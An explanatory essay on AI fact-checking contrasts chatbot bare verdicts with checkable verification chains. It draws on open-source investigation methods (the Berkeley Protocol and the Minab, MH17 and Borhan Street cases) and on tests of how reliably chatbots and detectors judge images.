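# Checkable verification chains and bare verdicts in AI fact-checking

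## What separates a bare verdict from a checkable verification chain?

Fact-checking means finding out whether a public claim is true and publishing the finding with its evidence. News organisations and specialist groups do it, as do open-source investigators, who work from publicly available material such as social media posts, satellite images and public records. In the past few years, many people have begun asking AI chatbots to check claims, including ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok, which replies publicly on the social network X when a user tags it. Chatbots reply quickly and often give little more than a judgement. A *bare verdict* is an answer such as "real", "fake", "true" or "false", with or without a confidence score, that gives the reader nothing to check. A *verification chain* is the ordered steps from a claim to a conclusion, each tied to evidence that another person can inspect.

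Take an invented case. On a Tuesday morning a photograph spreads of brown water standing up to the door handles of parked cars, with the caption "Graz yesterday, the whole centre is under water". Someone asks a chatbot whether it is real and gets the answer "Real, 92%". Someone else asks an investigator, who publishes five steps:

1. Two reverse image searches, which start from a picture instead of words, find no copy older than a post from Monday at 16:10. The investigator links to the post and to an archived copy of it.
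2. The person who posted it supplies the original file and two more frames from the same minute. That settles the picture's *provenance*: where it came from, meaning who made it, when and where.
3. A pharmacy sign, a tram stop and a church tower line up with street-level photos of one corner in Graz, and the investigator gives the coordinates. This is *geolocation*, establishing where someone took an image by matching its features to maps, satellite images or other photos.
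4. A poster at the tram stop advertises a concert later that week, and the weather service recorded a cloudburst on Monday afternoon. This is *chronolocation*, establishing when someone took an image, for example from shadows, weather or dated changes in a scene.
5. The fire brigade's log for Monday lists two flooded streets. The photo is genuine and shows Graz on the stated day, but "the whole centre" is false.

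### Three questions inside "is this real?"

The chatbot and the investigator agree that the photograph is real, but a reader who stopped at "Real, 92%" would still believe something false about Graz. Asking whether a photograph is real combines three questions: whether the file is synthetic or edited, whether it shows the stated place at the stated time, and whether the claim attached to it is true.

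The answers can occur in any combination. An untouched photo may show a flood in another country three years ago, so the file is authentic but the place and date are wrong. An AI-generated picture can accompany a true report that Graz flooded. A genuine photo of the right street on the right day can accompany a false story that somebody opened a dam on purpose. Software that estimates how likely a picture is to be machine-made assesses only the file, so if the 92% came from such a detector, it has no bearing on what happened in Graz.

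In an experiment described in DW's *Fact check* (2025), journalists at the German broadcaster asked Grok for the date, location and origin of a picture of a burning aircraft hangar, which they judged to be AI-generated. Grok variously placed it at airports in England, Colorado and Vietnam. Asking where and when a picture was taken presupposes that it is a photograph, and nothing in Grok's replies tested that. Grok also treated part of a TikTok watermark as evidence that the picture was genuine, though a watermark is evidence of where a picture has circulated, not of how it was made.

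Most fact-checking requests to Grok are about whether a claim is true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 posts from January and February 2026 in which X users asked Grok to check something. Among the queries with a recovered answer, 89.8% questioned the truth of a claim, 5% the authenticity of an image or video, and 4.6% the attribution of a quotation. The image and video share is probably too low, because the search included phrases such as "is this true" and "fact-check this" but not "is this real".

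### From a label to a chain that outsiders can repeat

Between "Real" and the investigator's five steps lie several intermediate forms, each of which gives the reader a little more to work with.

| Output | In the flood case | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Real" | Take it or leave it |
| Label with score | "Real, 92%" | Weigh it, given a record of how often such scores prove right |
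| Label with explanation | "Real: the reflections look natural and reports mention flooding" | Judge whether the reasoning sounds plausible |
| Label with links | The same, with a weather page and a news story | Open the pages and look for support |
| Logged steps with stored evidence | Every search, a saved copy of every page, every judgement along the way | Find the step that settled the matter |
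| Chain that outsiders can repeat | Coordinates, archived post, dated poster, fire brigade log | Do the work again and compare results |

A score is meaningful only if the system is calibrated, so that about 92 of every 100 pictures it rates at 92% turn out to be real, and a reader with one picture cannot test that. An explanation is harder to classify. "Reports mention flooding" looks like evidence, but it names no report to look up, so for the reader the verdict is still bare. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, warn that an explanation can sound reasonable without following from the evidence.

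Most of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's sample also gave only vague explanations. A language model classified 59.8% as referring to unnamed reports or searches and 9.8% as asserting a verdict with no evidence, so roughly seven in ten gave the reader no specific source to look up. The other 30.4% named a source or gave a link.

Links are an improvement, but a linked page can change or vanish, and a list of five links does not show which one decided the question. An *evidence ledger* addresses both problems by storing a record of each source, reading and judgement that went into a verdict. Kekatos and colleagues ask for something close to this, which they call a "warrant". It is a statement, separate from the verdict and checkable on its own, of what the system guarantees and on what grounds. It would identify the document that decided the verdict and the conditions that would reverse the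 judgement.

### Inspectable, replicable, faithful, contestable

An output is *inspectable* when a person can open the evidence and read the steps that lead from it to the conclusion. It is *replicable* when another person can repeat the chain from the same evidence and reach the same result. Suppose the investigator had replaced the geolocation with a statement that a trusted contact in Graz recognised the street, and had printed the contact's message with the name removed. That step would be inspectable but not replicable, because nobody outside the investigation could repeat it.

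A reported chain is *faithful* when it matches what the system did to reach its answer. A model that has seen a captioned copy of the flood photo might answer "Graz" on that basis, then write up a neat comparison of the pharmacy sign and the church tower. A reader who repeats the comparison will find that it holds, so the chain is replicable but not faithful. This matters because the model may produce an equally neat comparison for the next photo when it has only guessed the street. Conversely, a detector that reports only "classifier output 0.92, threshold 0.5" gives a faithful account of its working but leaves the reader with nothing to inspect.

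A verdict is *contestable* when a person can challenge a particular step and the result changes if the challenge is right. Even a fully replicable chain is not contestable if it is on a page that nobody maintains, because a reader may prove that the concert poster dates from last year and still have no way to get the label changed. Contestability depends at least partly on inspectability, since nobody can challenge a step they cannot see. It does not depend on replicability, because an editor can withdraw the anonymous contact's testimony, and the verdict with it, once a resident shows that the street was dry. A chatbot's verdict is not contestable if it switches from "real" to "fake" whenever a user objects, since a bad objection would change it just as easily.

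None of this guarantees truth. Two street corners can look alike, and ten people can repeat the same mistaken match.

### How a chatbot's answer and a professional fact-check come about

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. When the chatbot has web search, the model turns the user's question into search queries, a search engine returns pages, and software places passages from those pages in the model's input. The model then writes a reply using the passages and what it learned in training. Many models first write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, which the user may see in full, in summary or not at all.

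Purpose-built systems divide the job into more steps. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) describes one that can break a claim into sub-questions and search for evidence on each. It marks the evidence as supporting, refuting or inconclusive, then combines those marks into an overall label of supported, refuted or not enough evidence. Such a system already contains the queries, passages and intermediate judgements needed to build a chain, so showing users only the label is a design choice.

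Developers can train or judge a model by whether its final answer is correct (*outcome supervision*) or by whether each step of its reasoning is correct (*process supervision*). A model trained only on outcomes may correctly label photographs as real through reasoning that no investigator would accept.

Kekatos and colleagues use ethnographies, interviews and the profession's own code to describe the routine that professional fact-checkers follow. It runs from monitoring public debate, through choosing a claim, putting it in checkable form and weighing the evidence, to correcting published verdicts. For images and video, fact-checkers examine provenance, source, date, location and motivation. The published article includes the justification for the verdict, so readers can see which source decided it and how the claim was interpreted, and they can disagree with how the evidence was weighed.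 The International Fact-Checking Network's code requires certified signatories to give sources "in enough detail that readers can replicate" the check.

Many fact-checkers also add a rating to their articles, but there is no agreed way to convert one organisation's ratings into another's. PolitiFact's Truth-O-Meter has six points, while another organisation's scale has five and ends in "uncheckable". A human rating without its article is as bare as a verdict that a chatbot gives without evidence.

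### How many people ask, and the case for a short answer

Surveys give very different figures for how many people check things with chatbots, mostly because they measure different things. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 poll of 1,000 US adults, about 24% said they use chatbots to fact-check something they saw online or heard from someone. Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reported a narrower measure. In an October Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults, 8% were using chatbots for information about that autumn's elections. Of that group, 71% used them to check things they had heard or read elsewhere, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). So about 6% of all adults were using chatbots to check information about the elections.

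*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports from a multi-country survey that 38% of people had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. In the same survey, 18% had used it to answer factual questions. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) found that 10% of people get news from a chatbot each week, and that a third of those users ask it to assess how reliable a news source is.

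Requests on X are public, so researchers can count them. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) found 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to the Grok and Perplexity bots between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two. (Wack and Warren cite a count of 1,555,275 from the same research.) In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sorted 169,137 exchanges with Grok in many languages by what the user wanted, and found that 17.8% sought verification. However, Wack and Warren coded 24.4% of their queries as rhetorical or as containing no question.

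A short answer has clear advantages for these people. It is quick to read and arrives in seconds, which is largely what they came for. In Simon's survey, 64% of people chose faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, while 21% chose more reliable information. Often the realistic alternative is no check at all. Of the posts that users queried in Wack and Warren's final sample, 84.4% had received no Community Note, the crowd-written correction that X can display under a post, and only 3.3% had one on display. Human checkers also concentrate on falsehoods, so a person who doubts an accurate story will seldom find a professional article confirming it. "True" and "Mostly True" make up 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts and 29% of those at Snopes, another fact-checking site, whereas Grok judged 51.4% of the questioned posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true.

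Bare verdicts can also be about as good as expert ones. Wack and Warren note that on 188 posts, the verdicts of Grok-3, a model from early 2025, matched a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the professionals matched one another 59.3% of the time. Since professionals disagree on about four posts in ten, a verdict should come with the reasoning behind it, because a label alone hides the judgement call it rests on.

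High average accuracy does little for someone checking one photograph. Indicator, a publication that tracks Grok's fact-checks, grants that Grok may be right more often than wrong at scale, but advises against trusting it on a single fast-moving story or an image from a conflict. With a bare verdict, as Kekatos and colleagues put it, "The confident mistakes look exactly like the correct answers." That invites *overreliance*, accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. In Simon's survey, 75% of those who used AI for factual questions trusted the answers.

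Roughly four in ten people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through from an AI answer to the news source, which suggests that some readers would look at a verification chain too. The Reuters Institute's figure is only 4% because it covers all respondents, and only 9% of people in the countries concerned use chatbots for news. A chain can also be useful without every reader checking it. In the Graz example, one resident who knows that the pharmacy closed last year could object to the step about the pharmacy sign, as long as that step is published.

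## How do open-source investigators make a finding that others can check?

A resident of Graz can object to the pharmacy step only if the investigator wrote it down, kept the evidence for it and published both. Open-source investigators have a routine for this and, since 2020, a written standard, the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, issued it for people investigating war crimes and human rights violations, whose findings may end up in court. The Protocol lists what to record at each stage, so that a judge or an opposing lawyer can question how the investigators got from a social media post to a conclusion.

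### From a post to a published finding

Under the Protocol, investigators start their record before the first search by noting the question they want to answer, what they already know, and what they are assuming. As they search, they note the search terms and search engine that led them to each useful item, but they do not have to save every result. They should also keep considering several explanations, because someone who looks only for proof of one theory will usually find some.

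Investigators first look for the earliest copy of the photo or video. They run the picture, or still frames from the video, through several reverse image searches and sort the results by date. An older copy can disprove a claim immediately, since a video that was online in 2023 cannot show last night's air strike. Finding no older copy is much weaker evidence that the footage is new. The original may have disappeared, or the file may have circulated in private messages before anyone posted it, so the Protocol recommends the wording "first copy found online". The earliest copy is also often longer and sharper than later ones, and it may lead to the person who filmed it, whose other posts can indicate whether they were in the country.

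Investigators then archive what they have found, preferably before analysing it, because platforms remove graphic footage and users delete posts. For evidence in court, the Protocol's minimum is the web address, the page's HTML code and a dated capture of the full page. Good practice is to also save the media file itself, any metadata (embedded data about when and how a device made the file), the surrounding comments and the name of the person who collected it, along with a *hash*, a short string of characters that a program computes from the file's contents. Altering a single pixel produces a different hash, so two people can confirm that they are examining the same file. The investigators leave the original untouched, work on a copy and log everyone who handles either, which lawyers call the chain of custody. These steps rule out tampering after collection, but they don't help if the file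 was already false when the investigator saved it.

Next, the investigator geolocates the image by listing fixed features in the frame, such as towers, rooflines and road junctions, and looking for a place on maps and satellite images with the same arrangement. Sightlines make the match more exact. If a water tower appears directly in front of a chimney, the camera must be somewhere on the line that runs through both. A second pair of objects gives a second line, and the camera is where the two cross. A good match rules out other places more firmly when the combination of features is unusual, whereas a single chain-store sign rules out very few.

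Investigators can use shadows for chronolocation. If they know the place and the date, the direction of a shadow gives the time of day. Its length provides a second check, because an object's height divided by its shadow's length is the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. Shadows are better for finding the hour than the day, because the sun follows nearly the same path on two dates each year, one on either side of the solstice. Investigators establish the day from weather records, posters, building work or damage that appears in one satellite image but not in the previous one.

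Corroboration means finding material that would not share the first source's mistakes. Five accounts that repost one clip amount to one source. A second camera angle, a satellite image or a hospital log can rule out that a single uploader has misled everyone, provided it came from someone else.

The investigators then write up the result. Under the Protocol, their report should describe the method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, and should distinguish between public material, restricted material and the investigators' own judgement. It should also include evidence against the finding, identify gaps and explain any redactions. Investigators should correct any errors they find. They must also record the software tools they used, and either the users or the developers must be able to explain an automated process in court.

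### Minab: what the videos establish

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, explosions destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school had once been part of an adjacent base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Outside investigators could not reach the site, and Iran had shut down the internet. A week later President Trump said that Iran had carried out the attack.

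On 8 March Iran's semi-official Mehr news agency circulated a seven-second video of a missile hitting a building in the compound. The investigative group Bellingcat analysed it first, according to the Associated Press' *New footage raises likelihood the US struck an Iranian school*. Its researcher Trevor Ball identified the missile as an American Tomahawk cruise missile. The argument is that the video shows the compound in Minab, the weapon is a Tomahawk, and only the United States is known to have Tomahawks in this war, so the United States struck the compound.

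Iran's foreign ministry later released two more videos, which Bellingcat examined on 27 March in *Two Waves of Bombing*. The first, filmed from just over 2.5 kilometres away, shows at least ten impacts in 50 seconds. Bellingcat matched the buildings, trees and water tower in the video to satellite imagery and traced sightlines back to the probable camera position, an electricity substation south-east of the school. It could then estimate where each explosion fell. The fourth explosion, 14 seconds into the video, was in the area about 200 metres behind the water tower, where the school stood. But another damaged building stood about 100 metres from the school, and Bellingcat could not tell from the footage which of the two the missile hit. It reported this uncertainty and said what would help resolve it, such as the full recording. It had asked the ministry for a longer version but received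 no reply before publication.

The second video is sharper and shows three Tomahawks just before impact, with the school out of frame. Somebody had added pauses and annotations, and a frame-by-frame check found what looked like two small glitches where frames were out of order. Bellingcat reported these defects and compared the video with other material. One of the three impacts also appears in the 8 March clip, seen from a different side. Satellite images taken after the attack helped to confirm that the missiles hit an IRGC clinic and two other buildings in the compound.

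Since the strikes in the two videos could not be synchronised, Bellingcat used the shadows to estimate when each was filmed, with the help of SunCalc, a website that shows the sun's position for any place and time. It estimated between 10:30 and 11:30 for the first video and between 13:30 and 14:30 for the 8 March clip. Anyone can check that these times would be hard to confuse. In Minab on that date, the sun is due south a few minutes before noon. A shadow points roughly 20 degrees west of north at 11:00 and roughly 45 degrees east of north at 14:00, so only a gross misreading would mix them up. Bellingcat still claimed only a gap of at least an hour.

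Shadows in a Telegram video of the smouldering school match the time of the first video, which puts the attack on the school in the earlier wave. Witness accounts agree. Airwars (2026), a London-based group that records civilian casualties, quotes a surviving teacher who put the first hit at about 11:16 and an Iranian news site that put it at 11:20.

The missile in the 8 March clip arrived an hour or more after the school had been reduced to rubble, so it cannot be the one that killed the children. The clip supports a narrower claim, that the United States attacked the compound with a Tomahawk on the day the school was hit. Early coverage did not make this distinction clear. Sky News' *New evidence challenges Trump claim about deadly girls school strike* (2026) reported that the video suggested a Tomahawk had hit the school. A report by the US broadcaster NPR, which OPB published as *Video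 appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026), placed the filmed strike "shortly after" the one on the school.

### Which links others repeated

Several newsrooms checked the 8 March clip themselves, including the BBC's verification team, in Thomas and Sardarizadeh's *US missile hit military base near Iran school, video analysis shows*, and The New York Times (2026). Their checks cover some links in the verification chain much better than others.

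| Link | What others did | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| The 8 March clip shows the compound in Minab | The Associated Press and Sky News geolocated it; the BBC team and the Times verified it | Independently repeated |
| The missile is a Tomahawk | An expert told NPR it was consistent with one; the BBC cited expert analysis; the Associated Press credited Bellingcat | Expert judgement |
| Only the United States has Tomahawks in this war | The Associated Press found no evidence that Iran had acquired any | Background fact, disputed by Trump |
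| Fragments that Iran says came from the school are from a Tomahawk | The Times matched a contract number, according to Bellingcat | Repeated for the type of weapon; Bellingcat could not verify where the fragments lay |
| There were two waves | The Times found a second attack on the base within about two hours of the first | Independently supported |
| A US missile hit the school | No outlet had footage that settles it | Inference from the other links and from context |

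The context strongly supports the last link. The Associated Press noted that US forces had been concentrating on naval targets and had acknowledged a strike near the school. Israel denied responsibility and had reported no strikes south of Isfahan, 800 kilometres away. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had released a photograph of the USS Spruance firing a Tomahawk missile on 28 February.

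On 9 March Trump answered the video by calling the Tomahawk "very generic" and saying that Iran had some. He was disputing one link in the chain, who owns the weapon, so reporters knew what to check. If Bellingcat had announced only that America did it, Trump and Bellingcat would have contradicted each other and nobody would have had any intermediate steps to examine.

Official confirmation has been slow and mostly anonymous. The Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Reuters (2026) then reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a fuller investigation. In May the head of Central Command said it was nearly finished, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Airwars notes that by June the United States had said publicly only that the attack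 "correlated" with its strikes on the base. Shortly before the Associated Press published *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), Trump was still telling reporters, "I don't think it was us."

*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In September Bloomberg described the unreleased review, citing officials involved in it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account, which says that the US carried out the strike and that outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI were among the causes. Hegseth's advisers then told staff that the report would not be released until after the November elections, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report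 Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026).

So officials have supported the open-source finding, but outsiders cannot inspect the evidence behind the official one. The unpublished inquiry also covers why the incident happened, which nobody could have worked out from videos, shadows or satellite images. A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that this information had not spread sufficiently between the agencies concerned.

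Airwars checked the death toll separately. In April a local prosecutor lowered Iran's official figure from 168 to 156 and gave names. Airwars does not include a death in its minimum count on a government official's word alone, so it looked for independent sources for each name. It found them for 152 and left the other names out of the minimum but still listed them. Its minimum has since risen to 157 people, all named, including 123 children. The number of missiles that hit the school remains unsettled; most accounts give two, but some give three.

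### MH17: a published chain that reached a court

No court has examined the Minab evidence, but one did examine evidence from an earlier Bellingcat investigation. On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Local people had posted photos and videos of a Buk, a mobile anti-aircraft missile launcher, travelling through territory held by Russian-backed separatists. Bellingcat and other volunteers geolocated these images and put them in order. They then compared the Buk's dents, markings and other distinctive features with footage of a Russian military convoy filmed the month before, and traced the launcher to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade.

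The Joint Investigation Team, a group of police and prosecutors from five countries, had wreckage, witnesses and intercepted phone calls that Bellingcat lacked. In May 2018 it named the same brigade. Russia's defence ministry called the videos fakes. In November 2022 a Dutch court found that a Buk missile fired from a field near Pervomaiskyi had destroyed the aircraft, convicted three men of murder in absentia and acquitted a fourth. The official investigators could have refuted the published chain, since they could open the same videos and had better evidence, so their agreement is more informative than another newsroom's would have been. But the process took eight years, and few findings will ever be tested this way.

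### Borhan Street: the right place, and footage in doubt

In both cases the investigators treated a matched location as a reason to take footage seriously. Georgia Edwards, Zuzanna Wojciak and shirin anlen, who work for the human rights organisation WITNESS, question how far that reasoning goes in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*. (OSINT, short for open-source intelligence, is the trade's name for this kind of work.)

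Their main example is a video that Iranian state media circulated on 15 June 2025. The video was filmed from a screen playing security camera footage, and it appears to show an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tajrish, in northern Tehran. Nobody disputes that the strike happened or that it killed civilians. Fact-checkers and forensic experts declared the video genuine, some because they had matched the buildings and compared the video with other verified footage. One investigator worked out the coordinates of two separate strikes.

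WITNESS then contacted specialists in detecting AI-generated media, who had doubts. Parts of the frame were blurred in a way that could indicate in-painting, the use of AI to fill in or replace part of an image. The explosion also seemed to affect the motorcycles and the people crossing the road unnaturally. The two groups never agreed, and WITNESS calls the case unsolved.

The two groups were partly answering different questions. A test can separate two explanations only if they predict different results. If the video had come from another city, the buildings would probably not match, so the match is good evidence that it shows Borhan Street. But the buildings would also match if somebody had taken real footage of Borhan Street and used AI to enlarge the explosion or add people. The match favours "genuine" over "altered" by the ratio of P(match | genuine) to P(match | altered). When the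 forger starts from real footage of the right street, both probabilities are close to 1, so the match is almost no help in deciding whether the video is genuine or altered.

Other footage of the same strike has a similar limit. It confirms that a bomb fell there, but supports the suspect video only on details that both recordings show. If the motorcycles appear in only one video, all the evidence about them depends on that video. WITNESS thinks the danger is greatest when doubtful footage is the only source or introduces a claim that nothing else supports. It also says major newsrooms validated a fabricated video of a real event, Israel's strike on Tehran's Evin prison.

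Better evidence about the Borhan Street file might settle the argument, but it is hard to get because the footage circulated as a recording of a screen. Any metadata therefore describes the second recording, not the first. Filming a screen also reduces sharpness, and detection tools do worse on compressed and noisy video. The original file from the security camera would help both groups more than further geolocation.

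The same test applies to the Minab videos. They also came from an Iranian news agency and an Iranian ministry, and one of them had visible edits, so a sceptic could suppose that somebody had inserted the missiles. The finding that the compound was attacked does not depend on the videos, because satellite images show the damage. The identification of the weapon depends on them much more. The other evidence for it is the fragments, which Iran also supplied, and the American statements about firing Tomahawks that day. Trump's reply also helps, since he disputed who owned the missile but not whether the video was real.

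### What investigators propose to change

Edwards, Wojciak and anlen name three assumptions that AI weakens: first, that a confirmed place and time make footage more likely to be authentic; second, that anyone can repeat a check from the same public material; and third, that openly available data limits an investigator's bias. Using chatbots in an investigation weakens the second and third, because a chatbot can give a different answer about the same picture when the question is reworded.

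The first assumption was always a rule of thumb. Crude fakes and recycled footage existed long before image generators, and a matched street was a useful sign of authenticity mainly because it took a lot of work to fake. WITNESS, whose tests date from late 2025, thought that convincing fakes of real locations were not yet a widespread threat but expected that to change soon. It was more worried about small alterations to genuine footage, which already required little skill. As such alterations get easier, a matched location becomes weaker evidence that footage is authentic, though it is still good evidence of where the footage was shot.

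The article proposes three changes to investigators' practice. Investigators should document every step and cite every piece of footage so that others can repeat the work. People who know the place, its language and its politics should lead investigations, since they are more likely to notice a wrong uniform or an implausible sign. Finally, investigators should learn how generative models work and where they fail. The article also recommends disclosing any AI assistance in an investigation and making access to detection tools fairer.

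These are sensible, but documentation alone would not have settled the Borhan Street case. Anyone could inspect and repeat the geolocation there without learning whether somebody had altered the explosion in the recording. It would help more if investigators reported two findings where they used to report one. The first would be that a strike hit this building on this day, with the evidence for it. The second would be whether the recording is an unaltered record of the strike, which may have to stay at "unknown".

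### Time, skill and evidence that has to stay private

Bellingcat had identified the missile in the Minab clip by the day after its release, but the rest of the work took longer. The analysis of the two further videos appeared four weeks after the attack, with three researchers credited. Airwars spent months establishing who had died, and the Associated Press published its reconstruction after more than 120 days. Someone deciding whether to believe a frightening video will not wait that long, and most videos are never investigated this way.

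The steps also differ in how many people can repeat them. A patient amateur can match a water tower to a satellite image or enter a date into SunCalc. Recognising a cruise missile in a few blurred frames takes specialist knowledge, and the Associated Press relied on Bellingcat for this step. The Protocol requires proper training for investigators and warns against letting amateurs identify people from their features. To reduce the strain of work that can mean watching footage of dead children many times, it also suggests turning off the sound on first viewing, working in pairs and taking regular breaks.

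Professional standards also have a drawback. The WITNESS paper argues that as investigations come to depend on expensive tools and formal credentials, expertise moves towards well-funded institutions in the Global North and away from the people who filmed the events and know the area.

Publishing some evidence would put people in danger. Most of those who spoke to the Associated Press about Minab asked for anonymity for fear of retribution. Bereaved families were afraid to talk, and the authorities had reportedly detained people for trying to contact foreign media. The reporters compared what a Minab resident told them with the available lists of the dead and with rights groups' accounts of the day, but readers cannot question that resident themselves. They also cannot question the anonymous American officials who described the military inquiry.

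Explaining where public footage was filmed can endanger the person who filmed it. Sightlines that show where a missile fell also show where the camera stood, and in a residential street that may be one person's balcony. Publishing the camera's location in Minab carried less risk because it was probably a substation and the government had released the video. The Protocol also warns of a "mosaic effect", in which several harmless details identify someone when combined. It tells investigators to leave out or redact whatever could expose a source or a witness, and to explain the gap.

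A reader who can see that a step is missing can at least give the conclusion less weight. Sometimes another person can check the step for the public. In the MH17 case, an investigating judge questioned witnesses whose names remained secret, and the defence could submit questions for them. The public could not repeat those interviews and had to trust that the judge had tested the witnesses' accounts properly.

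## How reliable are chatbots when asked whether something is real?

In February 2026 the British charity Full Fact added a step to its fact-checking. Just before publishing an article about a claim, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini. Once the article was online, they asked again. The first answers show how chatbots handle a fresh claim, and the second show how much a published fact-check helps.

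In five months Full Fact recorded 39 major chatbot errors, 33 before publication and six after. One entry in its list can cover several chatbots, so the number of wrong answers is higher. Of the 33 earlier entries, 27 concern a picture or video. In 16 of these, at least one chatbot mistook something fake or staged for a record of real events, such as an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window, a clip from a video game or a scene from an Egyptian television series. In the other 11, the mistake was mostly about the place, date or occasion. Grok and two Gemini models said that a gas explosion in Russia was a fire in Belfast. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified a Corpus Christi procession in Poland as a protest in Southampton. It also said that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated.

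Some of the wrong answers were very specific. When asked about a video of a fire in Glasgow, ChatGPT replied that it matched footage an Israeli outlet had posted on 26 October 2024 of a burning building on a named street in Tel Aviv. An investigator would also publish details such as the outlet, date and street, but the ones ChatGPT gave were for the wrong fire.

The fact-checks often helped. Every chatbot that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right once Full Fact's article was online. Grok cited Full Fact when it corrected its answer about a fake picture of burning ambulances, and a Gemini model cited it when withdrawing a false story about the commentator Katie Hopkins confronting Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. But two Gemini models still treated a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real. Grok had wrongly attributed a remark about Britain to Zohran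 Mamdani, the mayor of New York. In the second round it dropped the remark but wrongly denied that he was mayor.

OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had reached the models through an API, the channel that software developers use, which they said did not represent what ordinary users see. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. This second objection is serious because, when asked about a picture of a supposed rally in Wigan, one model described the back of a bus and another a car boot sale, which suggests that they may never have received the picture. However, people who come across a doubtful post may well paste the link too.

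Google also said that the Gemini models were out of date. That was true of two of the three, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest, appears in seven of the 33 earlier entries. When Google put the same claims to the Gemini website, it found that they were "consistently debunked". Full Fact's articles were presumably online by then, so the retest cannot separate the effect of a better model from the effect of the articles. Testing through an API also does not always make a chatbot look worse. An early version of *@Grok Is This True?* found that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers more often through the API than as the public bot on X.

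Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. The questions were also about claims that fact-checkers had chosen to write about, which are probably harder than most of what people ask about.

### Why pictures are difficult

In an earlier test, from 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University showed seven chatbots ten news photographs by professional photojournalists and asked whether each was real and where it came from. An answer counted as fully correct if it gave the right location, date and photographer. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, only 14 of 280 queries (5%) produced a fully correct answer. GPT-5, the newest model tested, was fully correct just over a quarter of the time.

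This is a strict standard, since someone who wants to know whether a flood is real may not care who photographed it. The chatbots did best on location, then date, then photographer. But a professional would have found all three quickly, because the pictures were widely published and a reverse image search leads to news pages that credit them.

Most of the chatbots seemed to describe the picture in words and then search for those words, rather than match the picture itself. Many photographs fit the same description. One ChatGPT model mistook a kitchen damaged by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, since both could be described as a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling. An early mistake also tended to lead to errors in later steps, as when Grok identified a flood in Valencia as one in Venice because of the words on a T-shirt. GPT-5 sometimes found the picture itself,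 which partly explains its better score.

All seven chatbots labelled at least one of the ten genuine photographs AI-generated, and ChatGPT's o4-mini-high mislabelled six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza on the ground that a thorough search had not found it in reputable outlets, but the photograph had been published and the search had missed it.

Chatbots also miss fakes. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, showed ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026) reports that without Sora's visible watermark, the three failed to recognise the videos as AI-generated in 78 to 95% of cases. ChatGPT failed 92.5% of the time, although OpenAI makes it too. beSpacific's *AI Fools Itself*, which reposts the results, gives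 failure rates with the watermark of 7.5% for ChatGPT, 30% for Grok and zero for Gemini. So the chatbots relied mostly on the watermark, and they lose most of their ability to spot a fake when someone removes it.

In NewsGuard's tests, chatbots rarely admitted that they had no means of telling whether something was real. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. In the other tests, they didn't warn users that their answers were guesses.

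### Detectors that return one score

Specialised detectors are an alternative to chatbots. A detector is a program trained on many examples to distinguish machine-made images from photographs, and it usually returns one score for the whole file. It can be very accurate on clean files because image generators leave faint statistical traces, often in texture too fine for people to notice.

Compression can remove those traces. JPEG compression makes a file smaller partly by discarding fine detail, and online platforms often compress pictures again when people upload them. *FAIR* (2026), a paper on making detectors more robust, describes compression as a filter that destroys the fine texture some detectors depend on. *TextRich* (2026) tested detectors on AI-generated posters, screenshots and other text-heavy images. The detector that did best on the original files became much less reliable after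 compression.

Partly edited photographs pose a different problem because most of the picture is still genuine. If someone adds a fire to a photograph of a real street, a single score cannot show which part was changed. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu found in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) that the accuracy of two commercial detectors fell from over 90% to about 55%, barely better than guessing, on some partly edited photographs.

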